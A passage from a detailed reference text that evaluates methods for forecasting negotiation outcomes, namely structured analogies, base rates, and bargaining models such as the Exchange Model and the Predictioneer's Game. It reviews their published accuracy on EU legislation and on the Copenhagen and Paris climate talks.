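The most quoted result comes from dividing the analogy forecasts by how many cases the expert named and how the expert knew the closest one. Experts who named one case were right 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who named two or more. When the closest case came from the expert's own experience, or that of someone close to them, forecasts were right 49% of the time, compared with 37% when the expert knew it at second hand. Experts who named at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest were right 60% of the time, compared with 39% for the remaining forecasts.

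The 60% figure rests on 23 forecasts, about three per conflict, so one different answer could have moved it by around four percentage points. When Green and Armstrong divided the experts in other ways, people with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than people with fewer, and those who rated their experience of similar disputes highly did worse than those who did not. Anyone who divides a small sample in several ways will probably find a group that did well. In the result's favour, Green and Armstrong had expected direct experience to help, and an administrator can apply both conditions before knowing the outcome.

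It is harder to tell whether the forecasts were accurate because of the method or because of the people using it. Except in ties, the rule uses only the case rated most similar, so a second or third analogy adds nothing directly to the forecast. Naming several might help an expert find a closer match, but it might equally be a sign of a careful, well-informed person who would have forecast well anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the experts' forecasts from before they listed any cases, but Green and Armstrong asked for forecasts only afterwards.

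The 60% therefore applies to a selected group. Experts tried the method 141 times, and only 23 of those attempts met both conditions. The share meeting them would probably be lower for AI negotiations, since few people have taken part in two comparable sets of talks.

Experts who discussed the dispute with colleagues were no more accurate than those who worked alone. They were right 42% of the time (22 forecasts), compared with 44% (75 forecasts), even though they spent longer and reported more experience in conflict management (a median of 14 years, compared with 5). Green and Armstrong recommended that experts work alone. But they had let participants decide how to collaborate and did not know what the discussions involved, so an organised meeting might still help.

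### Later tests by other researchers

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government schemes in an EU country. One gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. The experts forecast five numbers, such as the share of eligible students who would buy a laptop. Twenty used unaided judgment. Another twenty used "semi-structured" analogies: they listed and rated past cases but then made the forecast themselves.

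The average error was 95.0% of the true value for unaided judgment and 87.0% with analogies, a relative improvement of 8.4%. Analogies did worse on two of the five questions, and the overall gain depends on a single question about how many weeks it would take for half the eligible students to join the scheme. It took 3.5 weeks. Unaided experts missed by 7.5 weeks on average and those using analogies by 5.1. On the other four questions combined, the error was about 72% with analogies and 65% without. Even on the weeks question, the large errors in the unaided group came from its less expert members. Its more expert members missed by only 1.9 weeks, much less than equally expert people who used analogies.

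This was a weak trial of the original method, because participants named only about one case each and no rule was used to produce the forecast. The same study had more success with groups. Ten experts who used the Delphi method, without being asked for analogies, had an average error of 69%. Five others met in person, pooled their analogies and agreed on forecasts with an error of 43%. But there was only one such group, and all five members were highly expert. Their separate forecasts already had an average error of about 64%, and more than half of their advantage over unaided judgment predated their discussion.

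*Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, by Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and Nikolopoulos, reports a test on 55 business students, described as "semi-experts". The students read a disguised description of a space mission and forecast its success unaided, then two days later with semi-structured analogies, and a week after the start in groups of six or seven. Everyone got two yes-or-no questions right, so the comparison depends on one question, in which students chose among five bands for how fully the mission would achieve its objectives.

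Unaided forecasts were right 22.64% of the time, forecasts using analogies 27.27% and group forecasts 57.14%. Chance accuracy was 20%. The first two percentages correspond to 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so apparently the same number of students were right with analogies as without, and the percentage rose because fewer took part. The group percentage corresponds to four out of seven, although the study describes eight groups. When they forecast in groups, the students were seeing the question for the third time and had an internet connection.

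The three studies' figures are not comparable. Green and Armstrong measured how often forecasters picked the actual decision from a list. Nikolopoulos and colleagues divided each miss by the true value, which gives most weight to questions with small answers. A typical unaided miss of 22 percentage points counted as an error of 146% on the question whose answer was 15%, while a miss of 10 points counted as 12% on the laptop question, whose answer was 87%. Litsiou and colleagues counted correct answers, as Green and Armstrong did, but for only one project. Because both later studies let the experts make the final forecast, the closest figure from Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts is the 42% for experts' own predictions.

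Experts in the two later studies predicted how many people would take up an offer and whether a spacecraft would work, not how a negotiation would end. *Long-Term Economic Forecasting with Structured Analogies and Interaction Groups* (Alghassab, Nikolopoulos and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to economies but was not designed to evaluate its accuracy. The evidence on how well the method forecasts bargaining still comes only from the eight conflicts.

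### Choosing cases to suit a conclusion

The fixed rule prevents experts from ignoring their own cases, but it does not control which cases they list. They also know how each case ended when they rate its similarity, so someone who expects a deal can give the successful talks an 8 and the failed ones a 5. The 22 contradictory forecasts suggest that experts did not always do this, since their ratings in those forecasts pointed to a different outcome from the one they predicted.

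The method's inventors provided the clearest example of the danger. *Research on forecasting for the manmade global warming alarm* (2011) concludes that concern about global warming comes from "an anti-scientific political movement", despite strong evidence that human activity is warming the climate. It then continues, "Having come to this conclusion, we turned to the 'structured analogies' method". The search produced 26 earlier environmental alarms, and according to *Forecasting global climate change* (2015), the alarming forecasts were wrong in all 26 cases.

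All 26 cases had the same outcome, so any rule would have produced the same forecast. The result depended on which alarms counted as similar and on who judged that they had been false. The statistician Andrew Gelman, on his blog (2013), found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". The stated procedure had safeguards, including nominations from experts with different viewpoints and a rule chosen in advance. It would have been safer to have people with no stake in the answer screen the cases and code their outcomes, and to publish the rejected cases with the reasons for rejecting them.

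### Close analogies and base rates

Another way to limit selection is to define a class of cases first and then count every outcome in it. Green and Armstrong retell a story of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a school curriculum in Israel and expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague about similar projects. The colleague said that about 40% of the teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had estimated a base rate rather than looking for the closest match, and then added that this team was probably below average.

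A base rate is much less sensitive to any one case. Suppose 10 of 40 past fishery negotiations ended in a binding quota, a base rate of 25%. Adding the tuna talks raises it to 27% (11 of 41), whereas adding them in the earlier example reversed the forecast. The choice of class can still change the answer. If only eight of the 40 negotiations involved three countries, and four of those eight produced binding quotas, the base rate for three-country negotiations is 50%. Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), advised using more than one class and thinking harder if their statistics disagree.

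Some evidence suggests that broad classes work better. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that a reference class did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker in private-equity investment decisions. They also combined a reference class with similarity ratings to forecast film revenues, and got better forecasts than regression models did. Neither test involved bargaining, and there are far fewer treaties than films from which to build a reference class.

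Evidence from geopolitical forecasting is less clear. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 55,463 explanations that people had written for their forecasts. Forecasters who considered the present situation but not past events tended to be less accurate. But neither analogies nor statistical reasoning, which includes base rates, helped much in predicting accuracy once the researchers took other features of the explanations into account. Half of the explanations were 35 words or shorter, so an "analogy" was often a passing mention rather than a list of rated cases. The results are also correlations, and better forecasters may simply be more likely to think of the past.

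## Bargaining models and their record

Bargaining models calculate the settlement from each party's position, influence and salience (how much it cares about the issue) in the current negotiation, whereas structured analogies start from negotiations that have already ended. Using a model also differs from asking a game theorist for an opinion, as Green did, because people who run the same model on the same numbers get the same forecast, and others can check the calculation.

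The numbers used in these models are estimates, usually by specialists in the country or issue. For example, before the 2015 Paris climate conference, Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (*Predicting Paris*, 2016) placed 16 countries and blocs on 0–100 scales for 13 issues. They took the positions from 185 negotiating documents and from interviews. They estimated salience from how often and how strongly each party had raised an issue, and influence from their own judgment and, separately, that of a team of negotiators.

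### The compromise model

The compromise model is the weighted average introduced earlier. As a formula:

predicted outcome = sum of (influence × salience × position) ÷ sum of (influence × salience)

Suppose three states are negotiating over inspections, where 0 means none and 100 means unannounced visits to any site.

| State | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) | Weight × position |
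|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 80 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 60 | 5,400 | 216,000 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 90 | 5,400 | 486,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **18,800** | **782,000** |

The prediction is 782,000 ÷ 18,800, or about 41.6. If the analyst halves A's salience to 40, the prediction rises to 50.1. Two competent analysts might easily disagree about whether A's salience is 80 or 60, a difference that would move the prediction by almost four points. An error in a party's position shifts the prediction in proportion to that party's weight. C has 29% of the total weight, so coding its position as 70 instead of 90 lowers the prediction by about six points.

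The formula approximates the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in game theory. That solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains compared with having no deal. But the formula always produces a number, so it cannot predict that talks will collapse, and on a yes-or-no issue a result such as 41.6 does not correspond to any possible outcome.

The weighted median is closely related to the weighted average. The analyst lines the parties up by position and predicts the position at which the running total of weights reaches half. A small change in the inputs can move the median much further than the average. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (Scholz, Calbert and Smith, 2011) reprints the inputs for a dispute among ten European governments over whether to wait four, seven or ten years before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars.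 The weighted average is 7.4 years and the weighted median is 7. Raising Britain's salience from 90 to 95 hardly changes the average but moves the median to 10. The governments settled on 8.8 years.

### Trading concessions in the Exchange Model

The compromise model treats each issue separately, but negotiators often give way on one issue to gain on another. The Exchange Model, which the Dutch sociologist Frans Stokman helped develop, adds these trades. It starts from the weighted average of the parties' positions on each issue, and assumes that every party knows the others' positions and influence and how much each issue matters to them.

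Suppose two equally influential governments are negotiating over inspections and over how much money members will contribute to a fund.

| | Inspections | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| A's position (salience) | 0 (80) | 0 (20) |
| B's position (salience) | 100 (40) | 100 (60) |
| Outcome without a trade | 33 | 75 |
| Outcome after the trade | 17 | 100 |

A cares mainly about inspections and B mainly about funding. A therefore accepts B's position on funding, which moves the funding outcome by 25 points. If a change is worth its size times the issue's salience to the party, A loses 5 (25 × 0.2) and B gains 15 (25 × 0.6). In return, B moves from 100 to 50 on inspections, which lowers the inspections outcome by about 17 points, so A gains 13.3 and B loses 6.7. Each government gains 8.3 overall.

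B moves only halfway because the model requires both partners to gain equally. If B gave in completely on inspections, A would gain 21.7 and B only 1.7. This rule is open to dispute because it assumes that one party's satisfaction can be compared with another's. Sprinz and colleagues acknowledge this problem but cite laboratory experiments in which bargainers tended to share gains equally.

With more than two parties, each looks for its best trade, and a trade happens only if neither partner has a better one available. Both partners are then bound by it, and each may make further deals only if they do not hurt the other. After each round, the parties start again from somewhere between their old positions and their negotiated ones, staying closer to the old position on issues they care about more. The modellers usually run ten rounds.

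Trades also affect governments that take no part in them. If an important party loses more from other parties' trades than it gains overall, the modellers expect it to oppose the result. They can therefore use the Exchange Model to identify a risk of breakdown, which they cannot do with the compromise model.

### Threats in the Predictioneer's Game

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built models in which parties can also coerce each other. In his older one, the expected utility model, each party decides whether to challenge each of the others. The party compares the outcome it expects from a challenge, given both sides' power and likely supporters, with the outcome it expects if it leaves the other party alone.

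His newer model, the Predictioneer's Game, needs a fourth input, flexibility (he also calls it resolve). A party at 0 refuses any compromise, and a party at 100 would accept any outcome to get an agreement. Bueno de Mesquita (2011) explains in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* that the program then plays a separate game for every ordered pair of parties, because either one might move first. With ten parties, that makes 90 games per round.

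In each game, A decides whether to propose that B change its position. B accepts or makes a counter-proposal. A can then offer a compromise or try to force B to give in. B can answer a compromise offer by negotiating or by using coercion itself. A party that is coerced either backs down or resists, which harms both.

A "hawk" prefers coercion to compromise, and a "dove" prefers compromise. If coerced, a "retaliatory" party fights back and a "pacific" one gives in. Neither party knows the other's type, so each starts by giving each type a 50% chance and updates that estimate by Bayes' rule as it sees what the other does. Suppose hawks respond to a proposal with a threat 75% of the time and doves 25% of the time. If party B responds to party A's proposal with a threat, A's estimate that B is a hawk rises from 50% to 75%, and A may offer B more in the next round to avoid a clash.

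At the end of a round, each party moves to the weighted average of the credible proposals it received. A proposal is credible if it requires a smaller move than the party's flexibility allows, or if the party would give in to coercion. The next round starts from these new positions, and influence, salience and flexibility may also change. The program stops when the average party would be worse off after one more round. The forecast is the weighted average of the credible proposals, smoothed over that round and the rounds before and after it.

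The parties look only one round ahead, because nobody knows how long the bargaining will last. Bueno de Mesquita calls the stopping conditions examples of "arbitrary heuristic rules", and he also chose rules for calculating costs and updating the inputs. He left testing the effects of different rules to later work. So although the program finds an equilibrium for each two-party game, its overall forecast depends partly on choices that do not follow from game theory.

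### Tests on European Union laws

The largest published comparison of these models uses European Union (EU) decisions. For *The European Union decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson, Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König, researchers coded governments' positions, their influence and how much each issue mattered to them, covering 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative decisions. Different teams then tried to reproduce the outcomes with models of voting procedures, coalitions, trades and challenges. Achen, who evaluated the results, found that the weighted average did at least as well as any of the more complex models.

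Bueno de Mesquita later ran the Predictioneer's Game on the same issues and on nine others for which Thomson had expert estimates of flexibility. The table shows the mean absolute error on the 100-point scales, with the median error in brackets. These figures are based on all governments having equal influence.

| Model | 9 issues with flexibility data | 37 issues with no existing EU policy | 111 new issues | All 162 issues |
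|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictioneer's Game | 8.9 (7.7) | 16.9 (8.2) | 23.4 (12.9) | 22.8 (12.7) |
| Older expected utility model | 21.5 (18.5) | 29.4 (10.0) | 31.1 (20.0) | 30.2 (20.5) |
| Weighted median | 29.4 (20.0) | 19.8 (5.0) | 27.9 (20.0) | 28.2 (20.0) |
| Weighted average | 11.8 (12.5) | 19.4 (8.6) | 23.8 (14.5) | 22.5 (14.4) |

Across all 162 issues, the Predictioneer's Game and the weighted average were almost equally accurate, and the older model was clearly less accurate. The Predictioneer's Game was at a disadvantage because nobody had estimated flexibility for these issues, so Bueno de Mesquita gave every government a value of 50.

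None of the errors is small. If outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, someone who always predicted 50 would have an average error of 25. Bueno de Mesquita's article does not report how accurate always predicting 50 would have been. The mean errors are much larger than the medians, so the models came fairly close on many issues and missed badly on others.

Bueno de Mesquita argued that the full set was an unfair test because EU governments negotiate constantly and trade favours, whereas he designed his models for contests in which parties can threaten each other. He therefore looked separately at the 37 issues on which the EU had no existing policy to fall back on, and there his model's mean error was 2.5 points lower than the weighted average's. Talks on new AI rules may resemble these 37 issues more than the other 125, since they often have no earlier agreement either.

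But that lead depends on how he measured influence. The book's editors had used an index of voting power for majority decisions and equal influence for unanimous ones. With their figures, the two methods tie on the 37 issues, each with a mean error of 19.7. The weighted average is more accurate on the 111 new issues (24.7 against 28.0) and on the full set (23.7 against 25.8). Bueno de Mesquita reported both versions and preferred equal influence on the grounds that EU members treat each other more or less as equals. But for a further statistical test he used only the equal-influence versions, because they matched the known outcomes better. In that test, his model did better on the more competitive issues and the weighted average did better on the full set.

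His model did best on the nine issues with flexibility data. He wrote that its median error was about 50% smaller than the weighted average's, but the figures in the table give 38%. Its mean error was about 25% smaller. A difference of three points over nine issues could easily be due to chance.

A simpler model, a version of the Nash bargaining solution that takes salience into account, had the lowest mean error on the full set of 162 issues. Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010) tested it in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, where they asked whether models that include political power predict outcomes better than those based only on what the parties want. Its mean error was 19.5, about three points lower than that of either the weighted average or the Predictioneer's Game. It also had the lowest mean error in each of the four groups when they divided the issues by voting procedure.

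A model can predict the outcome of a negotiation correctly even if it describes the bargaining incorrectly. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson pointed out in *Bargaining in the European Union* that the models describe how individual governments change their positions, but researchers had tested only their predictions of final outcomes. If one government moves 20 points up and an equally weighted one moves 20 points down, the average stays the same, so a model that predicts no movement will get the outcome right. Someone advising a delegation would need to know which government will move.

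Researchers have since extended the EU data to laws passed after the enlargements of 2004 and 2007. Adding issues makes chance results less likely, but it does not make the bargaining less cooperative. All these tests also used outcomes that were already known.

### What "90% accurate" means

The models' reputation rests less on the EU results than on a claim that they are right about 90% of the time. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a political analyst and intelligence officer for twenty years at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Intelligence Council. He evaluated the older model, which he called Policon, in more than 1,700 cases. In 2016, Sprinz and colleagues repeated that Bueno de Mesquita's models were right over 90% of the time, in an article that also reported an average error of about 20 points for his forecasts of the Paris talks.

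The two figures are compatible only if "right" is defined loosely. Bueno de Mesquita wrote that the meaning of the 90% was "not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments did not explain how accuracy was measured. Green objected in 2002 that the government analysts who supplied the inputs were, according to Feder, also right about 90% of the time.

In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out half of the result. Feder used two standards: the model and the analysts both came close to the actual outcome about 90% of the time, but the model met the stricter standard, a "bull's eye," about 60% of the time, and the analysts half as often. If so, the model was much more precise than the analysts who supplied its inputs, and the 60% figure describes its advantage better than the 90% figure does.

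Feder also reported that whenever the model and the analysts disagreed, the model was right. This cannot refer to the looser standard of getting the general direction right, because both scored 90% on it. The model would have scored higher than the analysts if it had been right in every disagreement about direction. Either the disagreements concerned precision, or Feder was describing a different set of cases.

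Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had tracked experts' political forecasts for years, raised another objection. He wrote that a 90% success rate is no achievement for someone who predicts that it will not rain in Phoenix. He also suggested that the model might be doing no more than averaging does. Bueno de Mesquita answered with a list of 18 questions on which his model had been used, mostly by the CIA. They included who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, what the Philippines would do about American military bases, and whether the two Koreas would be admitted to the United Nations.

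These questions do not look easy to answer, but their difficulty depends on when the CIA asked them, and the dates are still classified. Predicting that a coup will fail is much easier on its third day than on its first. It would also help to know how often a simple rule, such as "nothing will change", would have been right on the same 1,700 cases. In a freedom-of-information request titled *Computer Simulations in World Politics*, Fenwick McKelvey asked the CIA for Policon's code, training manuals and studies. The listing shows the request as awaiting a response, with an estimated completion date of October 2023.

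The published forecasts are better evidence because anyone can check them. Bueno de Mesquita says that journals and books accepted or printed hundreds of them before the outcomes were known. In 1984 he wrote that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani were best placed to dominate Iranian politics after Khomeini, with Khamenei slightly ahead. Five years later Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. The forecast was specific, though both men already held high office when he made it. One success is also weak evidence of a 90% hit rate. Testing that rate would require scoring all the published forecasts by one standard.

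To answer the point about simple rules, Bueno de Mesquita fed 1980 data on about 100 countries into the Predictioneer's Game and compared its predictions of how democratic each would become with a forecast of no change. For the 1980s, the model's mean error was 16 points, against 8 for the no-change forecast. The model was more accurate than the no-change forecast for the 1990s (20 against 26) and for 2001 to 2008 (19 against 29). He ran the test decades later, so when he chose how to estimate the inputs, he already knew that many countries had become more democratic.

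He also reported that the model was right for 90 of 98 countries about whether their form of government would change, whereas predicting change everywhere would have been right for 72. But the model predicted no change for 22 countries, and his input data listed exactly 22 countries as full democracies with a flexibility of zero. If these are the same countries, the model did no better than a simple rule that full democracies stay as they are and all other governments change.

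### Rebuilding the older model

According to a New York Times article, Bueno de Mesquita could not publish the program for his older model because his former firm owned it, but he said his publications explained the mathematics well enough for others to build something close. Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, tried. They had to combine papers written over more than twenty years, and found undefined terms and contradictory formulas in them.

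Their version largely reproduced the published analysis of the car-emissions dispute. In two of the three diagrams they checked, every country they could compare fell into the correct quarter of the diagram, which shows who expected to gain from a challenge. The third matched only if the original had mislabeled a country, which they believed it had. Their results for a second published example were "wildly different" from the original.

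The rebuilt model was also unstable. The original papers used both 0.5 and 1 for the probability that nothing changes if a party makes no challenge, and switching between these values moved some countries into a different quarter of the diagram. The forecast delay also did not settle on one value. It was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 years after each of the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6 years. The actual delay was 8.8 years, so the model looks very accurate or quite inaccurate depending on the round at which the user stops.

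The original program may have been more stable. Its published forecast for this dispute was 8.35 years, rising to a steady 9.05 if negotiations went on a little longer. Both are closer to the actual result than the weighted average of 7.4. The extra calculation therefore seems to have helped in this case, though the modeller chose the example himself. Scholz and colleagues concluded that adopting the model would be premature. Their criticism does not apply directly to the Predictioneer's Game, which Bueno de Mesquita has put online for students and researchers to run.

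### How much the experts contribute

A model cannot correct a badly misjudged position. Bueno de Mesquita accepted this when he presented his book *The Predictioneer's Game* in 2009. He argued that decision makers can predict almost any international conflict if the basic input is accurate. So the people who supplied the inputs deserve some of the credit for an accurate forecast.

In the EU tests, most of the models' accuracy seems to come from the coded positions. The weighted average of those positions does not model proposals, threats or learning, yet on the full set it was about as accurate as the Predictioneer's Game. In computer simulations of EU lawmaking, Junge and Koenig (2007) similarly found that mistakes about what the parties wanted distorted the predictions more than mistakes about how decisions were made. Errors in the coded positions can also change which model appears most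 accurate.

The calculation seems to add something as well, because in Feder's figures the model hit the bull's eye twice as often as the analysts who supplied its inputs. Both findings can be true, since analysts may know where each government stands but combine that knowledge badly, as Green and Armstrong assumed experts do with analogies. In that case, a weighted average might have provided much of the same improvement, as Tetlock suspected. Bueno de Mesquita does not mention such a comparison in his account of Feder's study.

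On the nine issues with flexibility data, Bueno de Mesquita replaced the experts' flexibility estimates with 50 for every government. The mean error of the Predictioneer's Game rose from 8.9 to 22.2, almost twice that of the weighted average. Flexibility may be important in bargaining, but the experts may also have rated governments as flexible because they had already seen them give way. Bueno de Mesquita does not say when the experts made their estimates. Estimates recorded before the talks would rule out the second explanation.

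Other analysts may not produce the same inputs. Scholz and colleagues noted that Bueno de Mesquita had not published his method of collecting data from experts. Sprinz and colleagues were more open about theirs. Their own estimates of influence were highly correlated with the negotiators' estimates, and their main findings were the same with either set. This suggests that outsiders can judge influence fairly well. Flexibility is harder to code, because a government that says it will never compromise may be bluffing to win concessions, and an analyst who believes the bluff will wrongly score the government's flexibility as zero.

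## Forecasts published before the Copenhagen and Paris climate talks

Almost all the tests described so far used negotiations that had already ended. UN climate talks are the closest available test for a treaty on AI because nearly 200 governments bargained over one text, and forecasters using different methods published their predictions in advance.

### Copenhagen, 2009

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, but they failed to conclude a binding one. Bueno de Mesquita had predicted this failure by August, according to Grist's *The computer has spoken* (2009). He expected "a feel-good agreement" with "no teeth", according to ABC7 News' *Hoover scholar predicts U.N. climate conference failure*.

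*Kopenhagen klimaatverdrag niet meer haalbaar?* (Stokman, 2009) applied the Exchange Model to seven issues, with 11 countries and blocs as the parties, using estimates that two climate experts gave Stokman in October. In the simulation, trading concessions brought the parties close together on five issues. They stayed far apart on whether to extend the Kyoto Protocol and on whether China, India and Brazil would accept verifiable limits on the growth of their emissions. Stokman concluded that there would be no overall agreement.

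Bueno de Mesquita and Stokman were both right about Copenhagen, but Stokman's forecast was much easier to make. He published it on 28 November, when, as he wrote, it was already clear that no treaty would be signed. *Copenhagen and the consequences* dates one setback to the autumn, when it became clear that the US Congress would not pass a climate bill in time. Two recent summits had also "rudely dampened" hopes, according to the German Development Institute's *Every day is Copenhagen* (2009). Bueno de Mesquita's forecast deserves more credit because he made it in August, before most of this happened, although the word "fail" is vague.

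In *‘Predictioneers’ forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory*, the journalist Alex Pashley later credited Stokman with predicting a weak, voluntary agreement. But Stokman had said governments could reach that deal if the United States, China and India were allowed to make voluntary commitments. A generous reader could therefore have counted him right whether the talks collapsed or produced a weak deal.

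More than 100 traders also took part in a play-money prediction market during the conference, but CEEM's *The Copenhagen Prediction Market* gives no figures for its accuracy.

### How the Paris study worked

Six years later Stokman and Bueno de Mesquita joined Sprinz and others in comparing three methods of forecasting the Paris talks. The team used the 13 issue scales and the coded positions of 16 countries and blocs described earlier. On the scale for the legal force of emission targets, for example, 0 meant no binding agreement, 50 meant a binding agreement under which each country must have a target but need not meet it, 70 added a duty to measure and report, and 100 meant binding targets.

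For the expert survey, the team invited 104 people who followed the talks, and 38 replied between 9 and 20 September 2015, more than two months before the conference opened. A third were researchers and a quarter were negotiators. Most (82%) came from the UN group made up of Western Europe, the United States and similar countries. Each expert chose the outcome they expected on each scale, even if they wanted a different one. The team averaged the answers into a collective forecast.

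The team ran two variants of the Exchange Model. Governments could trade concessions across all 13 issues in the "inclusive" variant, but only within groups of related issues, such as finance, in the "restrictive" one. The Predictioneer's Game treated every issue separately. Nobody ran a role-play or asked the experts for structured analogies, so we can't tell whether either of those methods would have done better.

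The survey and the Exchange Model forecasts appeared in October, and those from the Predictioneer's Game on 10 November. For the final comparison, the team reran the models with a common set of influence estimates, which changed the results slightly. The headline Exchange Model forecasts had a mean error of about 23.8 points as first published and 24.4 in the rerun.

The experts and models predicted what an agreement would contain, but not whether countries would reach one. Kallbekken and Sælen, who ran the survey for Sprinz and colleagues, pointed out that their questions did not cover failure to agree. The modellers did comment on whether the talks would succeed, but too vaguely to score. In *Forecasting the Paris 2015 UNFCCC Negotiations*, Stokman and Thomson (2015) named three issues as serious obstacles but gave no probability of failure. In the Predictioneer's Game report, Sprinz and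 colleagues wrote that an agreement by the end of 2015 or soon after "may indeed be feasible".

### Which forecasts came closest

The table shows the forecasts and the outcomes as the researchers coded them. "Adaptation" means coping with a changed climate, and "loss and damage" is the harm that countries suffer despite adapting.

| Issue | Outcome | Experts' average | Exchange Model (inclusive) | Exchange Model (restrictive) | Predictioneer's Game | Error from guessing 50 |
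|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of duties between rich and poor countries | 50 | 39 | 38 | 35 | 58 | 0 |
| Checks and compliance on emission cuts | 70 | 43 | 44 | 58 | 50 | 20 |
| Legal force of emission targets | 70 | 60 | 45 | 51 | 53 | 20 |
| Legal force of adaptation commitments | 50 | 44 | 79 | 79 | 60 | 0 |
| Adaptation institutions | 50 | 52 | 65 | 65 | 67 | 0 |
| Volume of climate finance | 20 | 17 | 60 | 41 | 55 | 30 |
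| Who pays | 20 | 33 | 39 | 21 | 27 | 30 |
| Finance reserved for adaptation | 40 | 30 | 53 | 68 | 66 | 10 |
| Loss and damage | 30 | 29 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 20 |
| Strengthening targets over time | 65 | 42 | 30 | 43 | 35 | 15 |
| Emissions goal for 2050 | 10 | 29 | 69 | 58 | 47 | 40 |
| Emissions goal for 2100 | 80 | 33 | 91 | 86 | 85 | 30 |
| Advance review of national targets | 20 | 42 | 7 | 9 | 47 | 30 |
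| **Mean absolute error** | | **14.92** | **24.38** | **18.62** | **19.54** | **18.85** |

The experts' collective forecast had the smallest error. Their individual forecasts missed by 20.75 points on average, so a randomly chosen expert would probably have been no more accurate than the restrictive Exchange Model or the Predictioneer's Game.

Sprinz and colleagues compared the methods with a sign test, which counts the issues on which one forecast is closer than another, regardless of the margin. The collective forecast was closer than the inclusive Exchange Model on 10 of the 13 issues (p = 0.09), than the Predictioneer's Game on nine (p = 0.27) and than the restrictive Exchange Model on eight (p = 0.58). Neither these differences nor those between the models are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With only 13 issues, a method has to be closer on at least 11 to reach that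 level, so the test could have detected only a very consistent advantage.

The only statistically significant result was that the experts' average forecast beat the individual experts on all 13 issues. But the error of an average forecast can never be larger than the experts' average error, so the sign test could not have favoured the individuals. Suppose the outcome is 30 and two experts predict 20 and 60. They miss by 10 and 30, or 20 on average, while their average forecast of 40 misses by only 10. If they had predicted 40 and 60, both too high, the average forecast would miss by 20, the same as their average error. The study does show the size of the gain, 28%, which means the experts must often have erred in opposite directions.

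The restrictive Exchange Model predicted the content of the deal better than the inclusive one, which fits the team's evidence that negotiators dealt with finance fairly separately. But it came with a more pessimistic view of the chances of a deal. Stokman and Thomson had warned that separating finance would make an agreement "far more difficult", yet governments reached one.

The published Predictioneer's Game forecasts also included 95% confidence intervals for 11 issues. If these were ranges for the outcome, about ten should have contained it, but only three did. Sprinz and colleagues noted that the interval for the legal force of emission targets excluded a binding agreement with non-binding targets and a duty to report. They later coded the result as that kind of agreement. The model also predicted that talks on loss and damage would continue well beyond December 2015, and that talks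 on strengthening targets would probably continue well into 2017, but the Paris treaty covered both issues.

### Guessing 50 on every issue

The researchers did not report how well a very simple forecast would have done. The following baseline is this reference's own calculation from their published table. Someone who predicted 50 on every issue would have had the errors in the last column:

(0 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 0 + 30 + 30 + 10 + 20 + 15 + 40 + 30 + 30) ÷ 13 = 245 ÷ 13 = 18.85

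This is better than the Predictioneer's Game and the inclusive Exchange Model, and only about a quarter of a point worse than the restrictive Exchange Model. Coding positions, salience and influence for 16 parties therefore did not noticeably reduce the average error.

The comparison is even worse for the models if the goals for 2050 and 2100, on which Brazil and China had no clear position, are excluded. Guessing 50 on the other 11 issues gives an error of 15.9, compared with 17.1 for the restrictive Exchange Model, 19.3 for the Predictioneer's Game and 22.5 for the inclusive Exchange Model. The collective expert forecast had an error of 11.6. Sprinz and colleagues give 18.0 for the Predictioneer's Game, which does not match their table but would not change the ranking.

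The models could, to some extent, distinguish issues that would end near the top of the scale from those that would end near the bottom, which always guessing 50 cannot do. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was about 0.55 for the restrictive Exchange Model, 0.45 for the Predictioneer's Game and 0.56 for the collective expert forecast, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 none. With 13 issues, all these figures are very uncertain.

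The guess of 50 was also lucky, because it was the median of the 13 outcomes, and no other single number would have had a smaller average error. Guessing 40 for every outcome would have given an average error of 19.6, and guessing 60 would have given 22.7. The guess also benefited from some expertise, because the researchers had used interviews and the draft treaty to decide what each scale should cover.

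The collective expert forecast beat the baseline of 50 by almost four points. It was closer to the outcome than the baseline on six issues, further away on six and equally close on one, but the margins were larger on the issues where it was closer.

The experts do better when only exact matches are counted. They chose from a short list of described outcomes, and eight of the 13 results matched one of these. The experts' most common answer was correct on six of the eight. If each model's number is rounded to the nearest described outcome, the Predictioneer's Game was right on three and each variant of the Exchange Model on two. This is again a calculation from the published figures, and eight issues is a very small sample, but it suggests that the experts were good at recognising the kind of wording that governments would accept.

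### Climate finance and the goal for 2100

The clearest example is the volume of climate finance. Rich countries had already promised $100 billion a year by 2020, and the question was how much more governments would agree on. Stokman and Thomson predicted about $375 billion a year by 2030. The Predictioneer's Game gave a score of 55, or about $275 billion. In the end, governments agreed on an unspecified increase above $100 billion, which scores 20. Ninety-five percent of the experts had expected either that or no new target, and their average forecast was 17.

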